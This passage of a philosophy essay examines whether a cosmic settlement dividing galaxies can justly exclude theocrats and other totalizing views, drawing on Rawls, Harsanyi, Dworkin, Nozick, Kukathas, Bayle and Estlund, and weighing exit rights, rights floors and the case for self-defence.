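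In *On tolerating the unreasonable*, Kelly and McPherson (2001) distinguish being philosophically unreasonable from being politically unreasonable, and argue that justice requires us to acknowledge the claims of anyone who is politically reasonable. A believer might think that every atheist is lying to himself, yet offer atheists equal rights and keep her word. She rejects the burdens of judgment, so she is unreasonable by Rawls's definition, but Kelly and McPherson would count her as part of the social contract. Their standard suits a settlement better, because the other parties need her to keep fair terms much more than they need her to think well of them.

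In *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, McKinnon (2013) goes further than Rawls (1971). She argues that a liberal state should tolerate certain kinds of citizens even when they threaten its stability.

In *John Rawls and the Political Coercion of Unreasonable People* (2000), Marilyn Friedman objects that a Rawlsian government forces unreasonable people to obey laws they reject, and calls itself legitimate because everyone whose agreement counts has agreed. *Public Justification, Public Culture, and Domination* raises a similar worry about citizens who can't accept the values of the public culture and therefore have little or no say in what counts as justified.

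The natural reply is that somebody will be coerced whatever the rule. If every citizen's objection counted, a slaveholder could veto abolition, and his slaves would remain under far worse coercion than he would suffer by losing them. This is a good defence of overruling him, but it doesn't show that he has agreed to anything. Rossi (2012), in *Can Tolerance Be Grounded in Equal Respect?*, also doubts that a theory based on equal treatment of every conception of the good can draw such limits consistently.

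### Removing preferences and keeping the person

Harsanyi, the economist whose theorem leads to weighted sums of value, wanted to keep everyone in the moral community but exclude some of their preferences. His *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were calm. It then excludes even true preferences if they come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

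Harsanyi argues that utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. He writes that the spiteful man remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

Not every utilitarian agrees. Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart, who thought that even a sadist's pleasure was good in itself, and that we condemn it because of the harm that usually comes with it. Goodin explains why this position is embarrassing in *Laundering Preferences*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). If we judge outcomes only by the amount of utility in them, we can't distinguish between what a starving man gains by being fed and what he gains by having his sadism indulged.

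Dworkin would exclude more preferences. He would count only personal preferences, which are about what a person does or gets. He would ignore external preferences, which are about what other people do or get, even when they are kind, because counting them lets some people's interests count twice.

His example is a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose that of its 100 residents, 30 would use the pool and 40 the theatre. The other 30 would use neither, but vote for the pool because they think plays corrupt people. If the town counts every vote, the pool wins by 60 to 40, because each swimmer in effect gets a second vote from a neighbour who doesn't swim. If it ignores the 30 people whose only concern is what others do, the theatre wins by 40 to 30.

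Harsanyi would first need to know why the 30 object. If they hate actors, he would ignore their objection and the town would get its theatre. If they are sincerely worried about the audience's souls, their objection isn't malicious, so he would count it and the town would get a pool.

Now suppose the 30 are healthy people who want the town to build a clinic for the sick. Dworkin would ignore their preference too, although he would count the patients' own wish for treatment. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng similarly argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others, whether altruistic or malicious, unless it affects the happiness of those who feel it. The patients' happiness is already counted, so in theory ignoring the healthy people's concern does the patients no harm. In practice, the patients might be too few or too ill to make their case without others' support.

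External preferences are also hard to isolate. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. A white student who wants white classmates wants something for himself, but he wants it because of what he thinks of other people. Similarly, a theocrat could say that she only wants a home in a universe without heretics.

Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, gives another argument, about preferences that deny people equal standing. A planner who has decided to count everyone's wishes equally can't also count a Nazi's wish that Jewish people's wishes should matter less, because acting on that wish would undo the rule by which the Nazi's own wishes are counted. This argument is stronger than the one about double counting, but on its own it covers fewer cases, since the people who want a clinic, for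 example, aren't asking for anyone to count for less.

### Four cases

These criteria give different results for four views. The theocracy believes that universal obedience to its law would save souls, and would impose that law by conquest if it could. The militant abolitionist lives beside a share where slavery is legal and resembles John Brown, who seized the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry in 1859 in the hope of arming slaves. The total utilitarian wants every galaxy filled with happy lives but has signed a settlement. The suffering-focused party wants every share to ban the creation of any world with more than a minute risk of extreme suffering, and campaigns for this peacefully.

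| Criterion | Theocracy | Militant abolitionist | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper: have argument and public opinion failed? | Suppress it once it turns to force | Suppress him, read literally | Tolerate | Tolerate |
| Rawls in 1971: is liberty in danger? | Restrain it once it is a real threat | Restrain the slaveholders | Tolerate | Tolerate |
| Rawls in 1993: does the party offer terms that others can accept? | Exclude the view | Include the view | Include it if she would keep the terms when strong | Include the view, but refuse the strictest ban |
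| Harsanyi: is the preference hostile? | Count its concern for souls | Count all but his hatred of slaveholders | Count | Count |
| Dworkin: is the preference about other people's lives? | Ignore its wish to rule outsiders | Ignore him, but count the slaves | Ignore nearly everything she wants | Ignore nearly everything she wants |

None of the criteria excludes persons simply for what they believe. Popper comes closest, because the penalties for incitement would fall on individuals.

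Nearly all the criteria would let others resist the theocracy's armies, but they differ on a theocracy that only votes and argues. Popper and the Rawls of 1971 would leave it alone, while the later Rawls would give its objections no weight. Harsanyi would count its members' wish to govern outsiders, unless better information would change their minds. His filter is aimed at hatred, so it gives outsiders little protection against believers who mean well. If 10 billion such believers each gain 1 from a universal law and a billion outsiders each lose 5, the believers' gains outweigh the outsiders' losses by 10 billion to 5 billion.

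The verdict on the abolitionist depends on whether we judge his methods or the terms he proposes. He has given up argument for a gun, which is what Popper feared, but Popper can hardly have meant to protect slaveholders, since he wanted incitement to revive the slave trade to be a crime. Reciprocity gives a clearer answer. The slaveholder fails the test, because no slave could accept slavery as a free and equal citizen. Steiner would reach the same result by asking whose rights are being violated. The others could then grant the abolitionist's demand and still put him on trial if he killed a bystander.

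Whether the utilitarian reciprocates depends on what kind of utilitarian she is. Harsanyi contrasts act utilitarians, who would break a promise whenever that did slightly more good, with rule utilitarians, who ask what would happen if everyone knew that people broke promises in such cases. An act utilitarian who could safely take back the Milky Way would do so if she thought it would do more good, even after counting the effects on trust. A rule utilitarian would not take it back, because she would see that nobody signs a settlement with people who take back what they have conceded. The other parties would want to know which kind of utilitarian they were dealing with, but might find it hard to tell.

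Dworkin's filter oddly excludes the utilitarian's preference for galaxies, because she wants them so that other people can live happily in them, and that is an external preference. Someone who merely collects galaxies wants them for himself, so his preference counts. A planner who divided the stars by this method would give them to the collector. The planner could avoid this by ignoring only preferences about what happens in other people's shares. That would restore the utilitarian's claim to use her own share as she likes and still exclude the theocracy's wish to rule outsiders.

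The suffering-focused party asks others to accept only what she would accept herself, but whether they could reasonably accept her ban depends on how strict it is. They could reasonably accept a ban on torture. If she instead limited the risk to one in a million per world, and even the best-run worlds carried a risk of one in a thousand, her ban would prevent anyone from settling anywhere. If she accepts the burdens of judgment, she can see why honest people would refuse, and the others can reject her demand without excluding her or her view. A rights-based test like Steiner's could favour her more. If creating a risky world violates the rights of whoever ends up suffering there, the others would have to stop creating such worlds even if they found her terms unacceptable.

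## Giving intolerant communities their own territory, with limits

Most of the tests for excluding views would let others stop a theocracy from conquering its neighbours. But its members may ask only to live under their own law in their own territory. Supporters of territorial separation would allow this, however strict the law, as long as it applies only to people who choose it and only within that territory.

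The proposal is attractive because nobody has to decide whether the theocracy's religion is true or how much weight to give it in a formula. Its weakness is that many of the people in the territory may not have chosen to be there.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Earlier in the book he defended a minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He then tried to show that such a state could also be inspiring.

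Nozick begins with a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world you liked, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who would prefer another world can create it and go there. If you make yourself emperor, your subjects can leave for a world without one, and you aren't allowed to specify that they enjoy being ruled. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. *The framework for utopia*, by Ralf Bader, explains that Nozick defines a utopia as a stable world, and that there will be many utopias because people want different things.

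In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds and share a minimal state as their framework. The central authority mainly stops them from invading one another or seizing people and property. Within those limits, a community can be as illiberal as its members like.

Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian by how they would treat people who prefer another way of life. Imperialistic utopians, such as a theocracy bent on conquest, favour "the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community". Missionary utopians also want everyone to live in one pattern, but will use only persuasion. The Catholic Church since the Second Vatican Council roughly fits this description. Existential utopians, such as a commune that wants to be left alone, want their pattern to exist somewhere for those who want to live that way.

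Existential utopians can fully support the framework. Missionaries can accept it, although they will be disappointed until everybody has converted. Bader argues, against many critics, that Nozick excludes only imperialistic behaviour, not imperialists themselves. Imperialists may found a community, run it on their own principles and go on wishing that they ruled everyone else. They will oppose the framework only as long as other people disagree with them.

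Bader argues that it is not arbitrary to grant the heretic's wish to live as a heretic while refusing the theocrat's wish to stop him. Everyone's wishes about their own community can be satisfied together, but wishes about other people's communities conflict, as when two theocrats each want to rule everyone. This distinction protects much the same choices as Dworkin's rule against external preferences, without relying on his claim about double counting. The framework is still not neutral, because people who would prefer a different one have to live under it.

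Separation still can't satisfy people with all-or-nothing views, or anyone who hates what her neighbours do just as much from across a border.

### Two archipelagos

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas bases a free society on freedom of association. In his review of the book, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Andrew Norton (2003) explains that the title pictures a liberal society as a sea and its associations as islands that people can move between. Each association makes its own rules and enforces them on its members, and anyone who won't comply leaves or is expelled. Norton points out that Kukathas would neither give minority groups special rights to protect their cultures nor require them to respect their members' freedoms, whereas many liberals would do both.

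Kukathas also rejects the view of a free society as a hierarchy with one authority at the top. He prefers competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with very little left for a central power to do. In an earlier essay, *Cultural Toleration* (1997), he accepted that some communities might then leave children illiterate, arrange marriages or inflict cruel punishments. He defends this partly by arguing that states have also treated minorities terribly, so dispersing power is safer than trusting a central authority to correct everybody else.

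The blogger Scott Alexander describes a central government that does much more in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony on some empty islands. The colonies differ in every way their founders want, but they share a government called UniGov. Its army stops invasions and cross-border pollution. UniGov also protects each colony from unwanted outside media, so a colony that objects to television never has to see any.

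| | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between communities | The centre stops invasion and theft | Authorities overlap, with no supreme one | The centre stops invasion, pollution and unwanted media |
| People who want to leave | They may go, unless they signed a contract to stay | Nobody may hold them by force | They get free transport and a guaranteed home in the capital |
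| Children | Somebody must tell them about alternatives | Their community decides | They must attend a class on how to leave, and strict laws govern their upbringing |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats a group's right to exclude people separately from a person's right to leave. Without Alexander's guaranteed home, people could leave any community but would have nowhere to go if every other community used its right to exclude them.

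His rules also conflict with one another. A colony may shut out every foreign idea, yet it must let in a foreign teacher to tell its children where else they could live. The rule against unwanted media would also frustrate missionaries, who could preach only where somebody had agreed to let them. Someone who shared Augustine's fear for the souls of people in error might find this limit at least as hard to accept as a ban on force.

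### People who did not choose

Even if a colony's founders are all volunteers, children born there will not have chosen it. The colony will soon include people who are members only because they haven't left, so the case for separation depends on how easily people can leave.

Nozick wrote that "in some way it must be ensured" that children learn what alternatives exist, but he didn't say how. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, argues for lawsuits over schooling laws, so that adults who received too little education could sue their parents or their community's leaders. It also predicts that neglect would be rare, because a community has to trade with outsiders, which requires skills and brings in news. Neither suggestion would help much in a distant galaxy. A community with that many resources might never need to trade, and its members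 couldn't sue if they didn't know that courts exist.

Adults may also be unable to leave. In *Internal Minorities and Their Rights*, the philosopher Leslie Green pointed out that minority groups contain minorities of their own, such as dissenters in a strict church. The reasons for protecting a group from the wider society seem to justify protecting these internal minorities from the group as well. Green warned that a society that ignored them could become "a mosaic of tyrannies". He thought a right to leave was too little protection, because giving up one's religion or culture is so painful and risky that people who stay haven't necessarily consented.

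Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that women usually find it harder than men to leave their communities. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that they belong under a husband's authority. As a result, the women with most reason to leave are often the least able to. Being less able to leave also gives women less influence within the group, since leaders have little reason to make concessions to people who can't credibly threaten to go.

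Property is another obstacle to leaving. Hutterites, members of a Christian movement that practises common ownership, have no personal savings to take with them if they leave their colony. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give expelled members a share of their colony's assets. In *Living According to Conscience*, Elvio Baccarini and Julija Perhat argue more generally against Kukathas that a right not to be stopped from leaving is insufficient, because people also need the means to leave.

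A group can make a person's life unbearable without using force. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes white people who refuse to associate with a family of another race and shun any white person who won't join in. Although each is only choosing whom to associate with, together they can maintain something like apartheid indefinitely.

Alexander hopes the threat of people leaving will restrain oppressors, just as an employer has to improve conditions if all his workers can move to the factory down the road. But he also gives the best evidence against this. Americans can move between fifty states with quite different laws by renting a room somewhere else, and few do so for political reasons, because they have friends, families and jobs where they are. Bader makes the same point about Nozick's definition. If moving is hard, a community can be stable even though many of its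 members would rather live elsewhere.

Nozick's definition considers only whether the people now in a community prefer to be there. Bader notes that leaders could therefore achieve stability by killing or brainwashing everyone who was dissatisfied. Nozick can condemn the killings by appealing to the rights he defends earlier in the book, but the framework alone gives him no grounds to. The framework also conflicts with his theory of rights over contracts. The theory of rights lets people bind themselves to stay in a community, but a framework meant to provide utopia for everyone should release anyone who comes to hate it there.

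A community that can create minds could make beings who never want to leave, without having to brainwash anyone. An open border would then be no evidence of how well it treated them. The community could also create digital minds that suffer and want to leave but can't, because they exist only on their owner's computers. Rescuing one such mind wouldn't help its copies, of which there could be a million. Althaus and colleagues worry that fanatical regimes might exploit digital minds for profit even if this caused the minds extreme suffering, and that outsiders who weren't sure such minds mattered morally would have less reason to intervene.

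### One per cent of the universe

Fanatical regimes now rule few people, which is some comfort to the rest of the world. Althaus and colleagues warn that this comfort may not last, because fanatics who held only 1 per cent of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. On Forethought's count of 20 billion galaxies, 1 per cent is 200 million. If each galaxy held a hundred billion people, as in the common-sense utopia, 2 × 10^19 people would live under these regimes at any one time. If one in a million of them suffered something terrible, there would be 20 trillion victims, more than a hundred times as many people as have ever lived.

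Past regimes give little reason to expect that the victims could free themselves. Nazi Germany closed its borders during the war, and North Korea's are still closed. Althaus and colleagues observe that popular protest has never brought down the most totalitarian governments. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Advanced AI could make such regimes harder to overthrow by improving surveillance and perhaps by keeping a dictator alive indefinitely.

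Outsiders might not help either. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, but it can threaten to do enormous damage to anyone who intervenes. If defence is easier than attack in space, every regime may have similar protection. That advantage would help intolerant neighbours keep the peace, but it would also protect what each of them did at home. Althaus and colleagues don't conclude that others must disempower fanatics at any cost, since trying to could start a war.

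### How much should every community have to accept?

The usual answer is to combine separation with a rights floor, meaning limits that apply to every share. The minimum would be a ban on atrocities and a right to leave, with inspectors to check that communities respect both. But a community can make the right to leave useless in many ways, each of which needs its own rule.

| What a community might do | Rule that would prevent it | What the rule costs the community |
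|---|---|---|
| Kill or imprison people who want to leave | Ban both and keep the border open | Its power to punish deserters |
| Raise children who know of nothing else | Require lessons from outsiders | Control over their upbringing |
| Keep everything a leaver owned or worked for | Guarantee her transport and some money | Full common ownership |
| Create minds that can't want to leave | Restrict the design of minds | Control over who its future members are |
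| Hide any of this | Admit inspectors everywhere | Its seclusion |

A floor that contained only the first rule would offer little protection. A community could follow it and still flog blasphemers who were free to leave but had never thought of leaving. Nozick's later view was nearly as permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought a society should compel people to respect only negative rights, which are rights against interference. Such rights would forbid others to stop a woman on her way to the border, but wouldn't require anyone to tell her where it was.

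Together, the five rules set extensive minimum protections, and the theocracy may feel cheated. The United States Supreme Court faced a small version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Amish parents wanted theirs to stop after eighth grade because they believed high school would draw them away from the faith and eventually destroy the community. The Court sided with the parents. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because his colleagues had ruled without finding out what all the children wanted. If the parents were right about high school, no policy could have given the children a full view of the alternatives and also kept the community as it was.

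How much a community loses depends on what it values. A monastery that takes only adult volunteers could accept all five rules, and most would barely affect it. But a community that exists to punish sinners would lose its purpose under any worthwhile minimum standard.

The earlier bargaining model suggests that a floor can sometimes make a settlement easier to reach. With the odds of winning and losses from war assumed there, A and B each minded the other's galaxies nine times as much as they valued their own, and they could settle only if A got between 28 and 32 per cent of the galaxies. Suppose a floor halves the value of A's galaxies to her, but also bans the practices B hates most, so that he minds her galaxies only four times as much as he values his own. If A would ignore the floor after winning a war, she needs just over 29 per cent to settle, and B will concede up to 64. Her minimum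 hardly rises because she mainly wants to keep B out of the galaxies she gets.

A community that cares only about its own customs responds differently. If neither side minded what the other did, A would accept 10 per cent without a floor. If a floor halved the value of her galaxies to her, she would need 20 per cent, so twice as many people might live under her rule. The floor would then reduce total harm only if it cut the harm in each galaxy by more than half. If it removed more than four fifths of that value, she would need more than the 50 per cent that B is willing to concede.

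Somebody also has to enforce the floor. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* points out that Nozick's imperialists can vote like everybody else, so they might come to run the institutions meant to restrain them. Penalties can also harm the people they are meant to protect. In Alexander's fantasy, if a colony tries to keep someone from leaving, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field", which would hurt any other residents who were hoping to leave.

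If inspectors find that a community is imprisoning people who want to leave, they can do little unless someone is strong enough to free them. Where defenders have a large advantage, outsiders would need to agree on inspections, and on a way to act on the findings, before the community takes possession of its territory.

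## Can exclusion be justified to those it excludes?

Suppose the parties to a settlement tell a theocrat that they won't consider her demand for a universal religious law because she refuses to share the future with people who reject it. She can answer that whether to share the future is the very thing they disagree about. If only people willing to share it may decide that question, the other parties have decided it in their own favour before any discussion starts.

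Thomas Nagel begins *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987) with Robert Frost's joke that a liberal is someone who can't take his own side in an argument. Nagel thinks this a bit harsh, but he finds something obscure about the foundations of liberal impartiality. The theocrat complains that liberals take their own side, as everybody does, and call it impartiality.

The political philosopher Rainer Forst calls the general problem the paradox of drawing the limits. Popper argued that toleration needs limits. But Forst (2017) points out in *Toleration and Democracy* that wherever a society draws the line, the people beyond it will see an arbitrary act of intolerance. They have often been right to see it that way. In *Toleration in Conflict* (2013), Forst observes that people who refused to tolerate "the intolerant" often condemned whole groups, and that Jews and atheists suffered most.

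Forst replies that the word "intolerance" covers two different things. A man who persecutes heretics and a man who stops him both refuse to put up with something, but calling both intolerant assumes that neither has better reasons. For Forst, a refusal is intolerant only if it lacks good reasons. The dispute is then about what counts as a good reason. His critic Glen Newey accused him of imagining a level of justification above the conflict, and Forst accepts the charge because he sees no alternative.

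The theocrat could be asking for an argument from premises she already accepts, or for one that is sound whether or not she accepts it. An argument of the first kind would be much harder for her to dismiss, and Pierre Bayle tried to find one.

### A licence that only the truth may use

Bayle was a French Protestant living in exile in Rotterdam. The French authorities couldn't catch him for an earlier book, so they imprisoned his brother, who died in his cell in November 1685. Louis XIV had revoked the edict that protected Protestants a few weeks earlier. In 1686 Bayle published *A Philosophical Commentary on These Words of the Gospel, Luke 14.23*. French Catholics were using that verse, as Augustine had, to argue that Christ commanded his followers to compel people to join the Church.

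If Christ did command persecution, a persecuted Protestant can't object to violence as such. He can only object that his persecutors belong to the wrong church, and they will reply that he hasn't proved it. Bayle compares this to a trial that never reaches a verdict. He predicts that in the meantime "the strong will oppress the weak in good conscience" (modern translation, Open Book Publishers).

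One of Bayle's examples is close to the problem of whom to admit to a settlement. Missionaries ask the emperor of China to let them preach. Bayle thinks everyone has a duty to listen to people who offer to teach them the true religion, so the emperor should be inclined to agree. But if he asks what they will do once they have converted enough of his subjects, and they answer honestly that they will force the rest to convert, he has good reason to keep them out. If they hide the command to force conversions until they are strong enough to carry it out, they disgrace their religion.

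The theocrat's best reply is that the command licenses only the true creed. Other creeds may claim the same licence, but wrongly, like burglars who pretend to be police officers with a warrant. John Calvin took this position after Geneva burned Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553. As John Kilcullen and Chandran Kukathas explain in the introduction to their 2005 edition of Bayle, Sébastien Castellion had asked how anyone could justify killing over doctrines still unsettled after centuries of debate. Calvin answered that such doubt would undermine even belief in God, and that Catholics had no right to persecute Protestants because the Protestants were right.

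This reply is consistent, but Bayle thought nobody could check a creed the way a householder can check a warrant. Forst shows that the argument needs two premises. The moral premise is that people may not claim a right that they deny to others in the same position. The premise about knowledge is Bayle's view that reason can't settle which faith is true, partly because people's upbringing affects how they weigh the evidence. A believer may accept this and still be certain of her faith, if she recognises that it is a faith. But a theocrat who thinks the truth is plain to everyone who isn't wilfully blind will reject the second premise.

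Bayle has another argument for her. Christ's other commands, such as to be sober and charitable, apply to heretics as much as to the orthodox. If he had also commanded compulsion, every sect would have had to obey, and most of them would have been attacking the truth. God would have foreseen this, so he would have knowingly ordered an endless war, which a good God wouldn't do. This argument is strong against many believers, though some will reply that God permits other terrible things for reasons we can't see. It has no force against a totalizing view without a god.

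The symmetry argument works best against people who object to being persecuted themselves. If followers of a creed protest when others persecute them, they can't also claim a general right to persecute, unless they are willing to rest their whole protest on their creed being the true one. The argument is weaker against someone who expects to win every fight and has never asked for anyone's protection.

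### Judging only what people do

The parties could avoid arguing about which creed is true by judging only conduct. The theocrat could believe whatever she liked, and they would act against her only if she invaded a neighbour, imprisoned people who wanted to leave or broke some other term of the settlement. They would hold liberals to the same terms.

Bayle gives a good reason not to predict conduct from belief. John Locke refused to tolerate atheists because he thought people who feared no God would not keep their promises. In a 1682 book about a comet, Bayle pointed out that the crusaders had committed terrible crimes and that pious soldiers still did. He argued that most people's behaviour depends much more on fear of the law and on wanting others to think well of them than on their religious beliefs, and that a society of atheists could therefore survive. If he is right, a creed's doctrines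 are weak evidence of whether its members will keep a contract.

The theocrat can reply that the test favours people who already accept reciprocity, because the terms determine what counts as a breach. The others call it aggression if she sends soldiers across a border to save a billion souls, but they call it enforcing the rights floor if they send soldiers into her territory to free people who want to leave.

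She can also claim to be practising reciprocity. She says that if she were wrong, she would want somebody to force her towards the truth, so she is treating her neighbours as she would want to be treated. She may well be sincere, as R. M. Hare's fanatic was when he agreed to die if he turned out to be a Jew.

Nobody can follow the theocrat's version of reciprocity without first deciding who is in error. Two theocrats with opposite creeds could both sincerely adopt it and still go to war. They could both obey a rule against crossing borders without ever agreeing about God, which is an advantage in a rule for people who disagree. This doesn't prove the theocrat wrong, because she thinks saving souls matters more than having a rule both sides can follow.

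Still, a conduct test requires less of her than most alternatives, because she has to keep the terms but doesn't have to approve of them. Pius XII's reasoning shows how a believer could keep the terms while insisting that error has no right to exist.

### Choosing terms without knowing one's creed

Bayle advised his readers to set aside their own interests and their country's customs when judging a practice, and to ask whether it would seem reasonable enough to adopt if they were introducing it somewhere for the first time. Rawls turned a similar idea into a formal test in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own religion, talents or social position. He argued that they would choose equal liberty of conscience, because any of them might turn out to belong to a persecuted minority. Anyone willing to gamble on belonging to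 the dominant faith, he added, would not be taking her religious convictions seriously.

Someone who allows for infinite stakes may gamble for the opposite reason, because she takes salvation more seriously than anything else. Suppose there are ten creeds, each with a tenth of the population, and only followers of the one true creed are saved. If the creeds divide the future and nobody converts, one person in ten is saved. If they draw lots and the winner converts everyone by force, there is a one-in-ten chance that everybody is saved. (This assumes that forced conversion works, which many Christians have denied.) But a person who doesn't know her own creed has a 10 per cent chance of salvation either way, so she should prefer to share, because sharing spares her the persecution.

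A small change can reverse her choice. Suppose the creeds fight instead of drawing lots, and the true one has an 11 per cent chance of winning because God favours it. Fighting then raises her chance of salvation by one percentage point. If salvation is infinitely good, no finite amount of war and persecution can outweigh that gain, or even a millionth of it. But if the true creed would attract converts wherever people were free to listen, sharing might give her a better chance than fighting. She can't use Rawls's test to find out which of these assumptions is right. And if a creed promises salvation only when everyone has accepted it, sharing gives its followers no chance of being saved.

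The theocrat also has a reason to refuse the test. Most people can see why someone designing a tax system should ignore her own income, which has no bearing on what tax is fair. But the theocrat thinks the truth about God matters a great deal to how people should live, so to her, choosing terms without it is like planning a hospital without knowing which drugs work. Anyone who tells her to leave it out has already decided that it doesn't matter to the choice of terms.

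### Several claims to the whole

Perhaps the parties can refuse the theocrat without judging whether her creed is true. If ten creeds each demand the whole future, at least nine must be disappointed, so an even-handed planner could turn down all ten demands and divide the galaxies. The theocrat couldn't complain of being singled out, because the other nine would have received the same answer.

But a planner can also be even-handed by drawing lots. Each of the ten creeds then has an equal chance, and one has its demand met in full. If all ten hold all-or-nothing views, each should prefer a lottery to a division, so an even-handed planner who wanted to do her best for them would draw lots.

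Now suppose that only one of the ten, the theocrat, is all-or-nothing, and each of the other nine would be fully satisfied with a twentieth of the galaxies. A division satisfies nine and leaves the theocrat with nothing she values, while a lottery gives each of them one chance in ten. The division looks much better, but even-handedness alone doesn't explain why, because both methods treat the ten alike. The theocrat can also fairly say that only the lottery gives her a chance.

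The planner needs another premise to rule out the lottery. The most plausible is that living under someone else's creed is a worse loss than being unable to impose one's own, and that a fair chance of ruling others doesn't make up for the risk of being ruled. A planner who accepts this should reject the lottery if other people would have to live under the winner's law, even when all the claimants would agree to it.

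Bader's defence of Nozick depends on the same premise. Bader is right that people's wishes about their own communities can all be satisfied together, but this justifies refusing the theocrat only if such wishes should take priority.

The theocrat rejects the premise because she thinks being left in error is the worst thing that can happen to people. She may find this harder to maintain when somebody else wins the draw. If she then objects that her people should be free to live by their own faith, she is relying on the premise herself. If she objects only that the wrong creed won, she returns to the endless trial Bayle described.

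### Claiming that the standard is true

David Estlund thinks liberals should stop trying to avoid all partiality. In *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998), he examines the rule that nobody may use a doctrine to justify political power unless all reasonable citizens could accept it. He argues that Rawls can't use this rule without claiming that it is true, which Rawls hoped to avoid because such a claim seemed sectarian.

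The rule for who can veto political doctrines is itself part of the justification of political power, so it has to pass its own test. Suppose a rule gave the veto only to redheads. Many redheads would find this absurd and veto it. Such a rule survives only if everyone who holds the veto agrees that they and nobody else should hold it. Estlund calls a group like this insular.

The set of reasonable citizens may be insular, but so may other groups. Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a religious sect many of whose members died in a 1993 confrontation with federal authorities at Waco, Texas. Each member might think that all Branch Davidians, and no one else, should hold the veto. Their rule would then pass its own test, just as the liberal rule does. A state can't adopt both rules, because each group denies that the other has a veto.

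If a rule only needs to pass its own test, liberals have no reason to prefer theirs. Estlund concludes that they must say their standard is true, at least approximately. He means "true" in the minimal sense, in which "murder is wrong" is true if murder is wrong. Liberals need to claim moral truth only for this standard, not for any complete religion or philosophy, and they don't need a theory of what truth is.

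A Branch Davidian can reply that his own standard is the true one. Estlund agrees that the Davidian can say this, and that requiring truth may seem to comfort him as much as anyone. But his claim and his opponents' are not equally good, since at most one is true, even if neither side can prove to the other which it is.

This sounds uncomfortably like Calvin's answer to Castellion. But Calvin thought that being right about theology gave Protestant rulers a power that Catholic rulers lacked, whereas Estlund holds that even a true doctrine may not be imposed if any reasonable citizen objects to it. This standard must itself be both true and acceptable to all reasonable citizens. A liberal who claims that it is true therefore limits what she may impose on the basis of her other beliefs. Estlund still holds in the later essay *The Truth in Political Liberalism* that political coercion needs a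 justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view.

The theocrat has a right to be told openly that the others' procedure rests on the moral premise that nobody may rule another person on grounds he could reasonably reject. Calling the procedure neutral would be a mistake, and she could rightly object. Once the others state the premise and say they believe it, she can still disagree, but she can no longer accuse them of hiding it. Her own proposal also rests on a moral premise, as would a rule that admitted every demand.

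### Defending oneself without agreement

People may stop an attacker without first winning an argument with him. If the theocrat sends a fleet, her neighbours may resist it even if they cannot rebut her theology and she sincerely believes she is saving them.

Bayle needed this principle because of a difficulty in his theory. He held that the worst sin is to act against one's conscience, and that even a mistaken conscience has a right to respect. His critics saw that a man whose conscience told him to persecute would then have a duty to do it, and Bayle admitted that this followed. Solere thinks that commentators who find a contradiction here have confused two objections. Bayle's practical advice doesn't depend on persuading the persecutor. He doubted that many persecutors had searched honestly for the truth, and he wanted to correct those who had. Meanwhile, others should restrain the persecutors.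 As Kilcullen and Kukathas summarise his position, we must not persecute would-be persecutors, but we may take precautions to prevent them from ever having the power to act on their beliefs.

Persecutors also say that they are defending themselves, because heresy destroys souls or leads to rebellion. In Calvin's time many people thought the authorities should suppress the Anabaptists, a Protestant sect that rejected civil authority, because the sect seemed dangerous. A theocrat can say that her neighbours' unbelief threatens her children. Democracies have similar disputes. Forst mentions in *Between Domination and Justice* (2017) that some people think democratic toleration requires a ban on right-wing political activities, while others call such a ban intolerant.

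Bayle dealt with zealots by drawing them away from the disputed doctrines and back to rules that both sides accept, such as those against murder and theft. The same method helps to distinguish defence from persecution. The theocrat agrees that being shot or driven from her home is an injury, but her neighbours don't agree that hearing a heretic preach is one. This doesn't refute her, since she may still insist that the preaching does far more harm, but it lets everyone else judge her claim without first settling whether her theology is true.

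The method also allows people to defend others. A slaveholder would call being whipped an injury, so an abolitionist can appeal to a harm they both recognise. The method helps less with animals or digital minds, because the parties may disagree about whether there is anybody there to injure.

Self-defence is a weaker justification when the danger lies far in the future. If galaxies provide the means to fight, the theocrat's neighbours may want to give her fewer of them now, so that she can never attack. But she can reason the same way about them, and if both sides act on such fears, they may start the war they were trying to prevent. Measures that everyone accepts and can later relax, such as limits on weapons with inspections on both sides, would be easier to justify.

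### Demands, views and persons

For each case, the table shows which premise the theocrat can still reject and what the others could justify excluding if that premise is sound.

| Answer | Premise she can reject | What it could justify excluding |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Nobody can prove a creed to those who reject it | Her demand for a licence to suppress other creeds |
| Conduct | Rules that both sides can follow matter more than which side is right | Her demand to cross borders, and persons who break the terms |
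| Choice without knowing one's creed | Religious truth should play no part in choosing the terms | Her demand for a universal law, if nobody gambles on infinite stakes |
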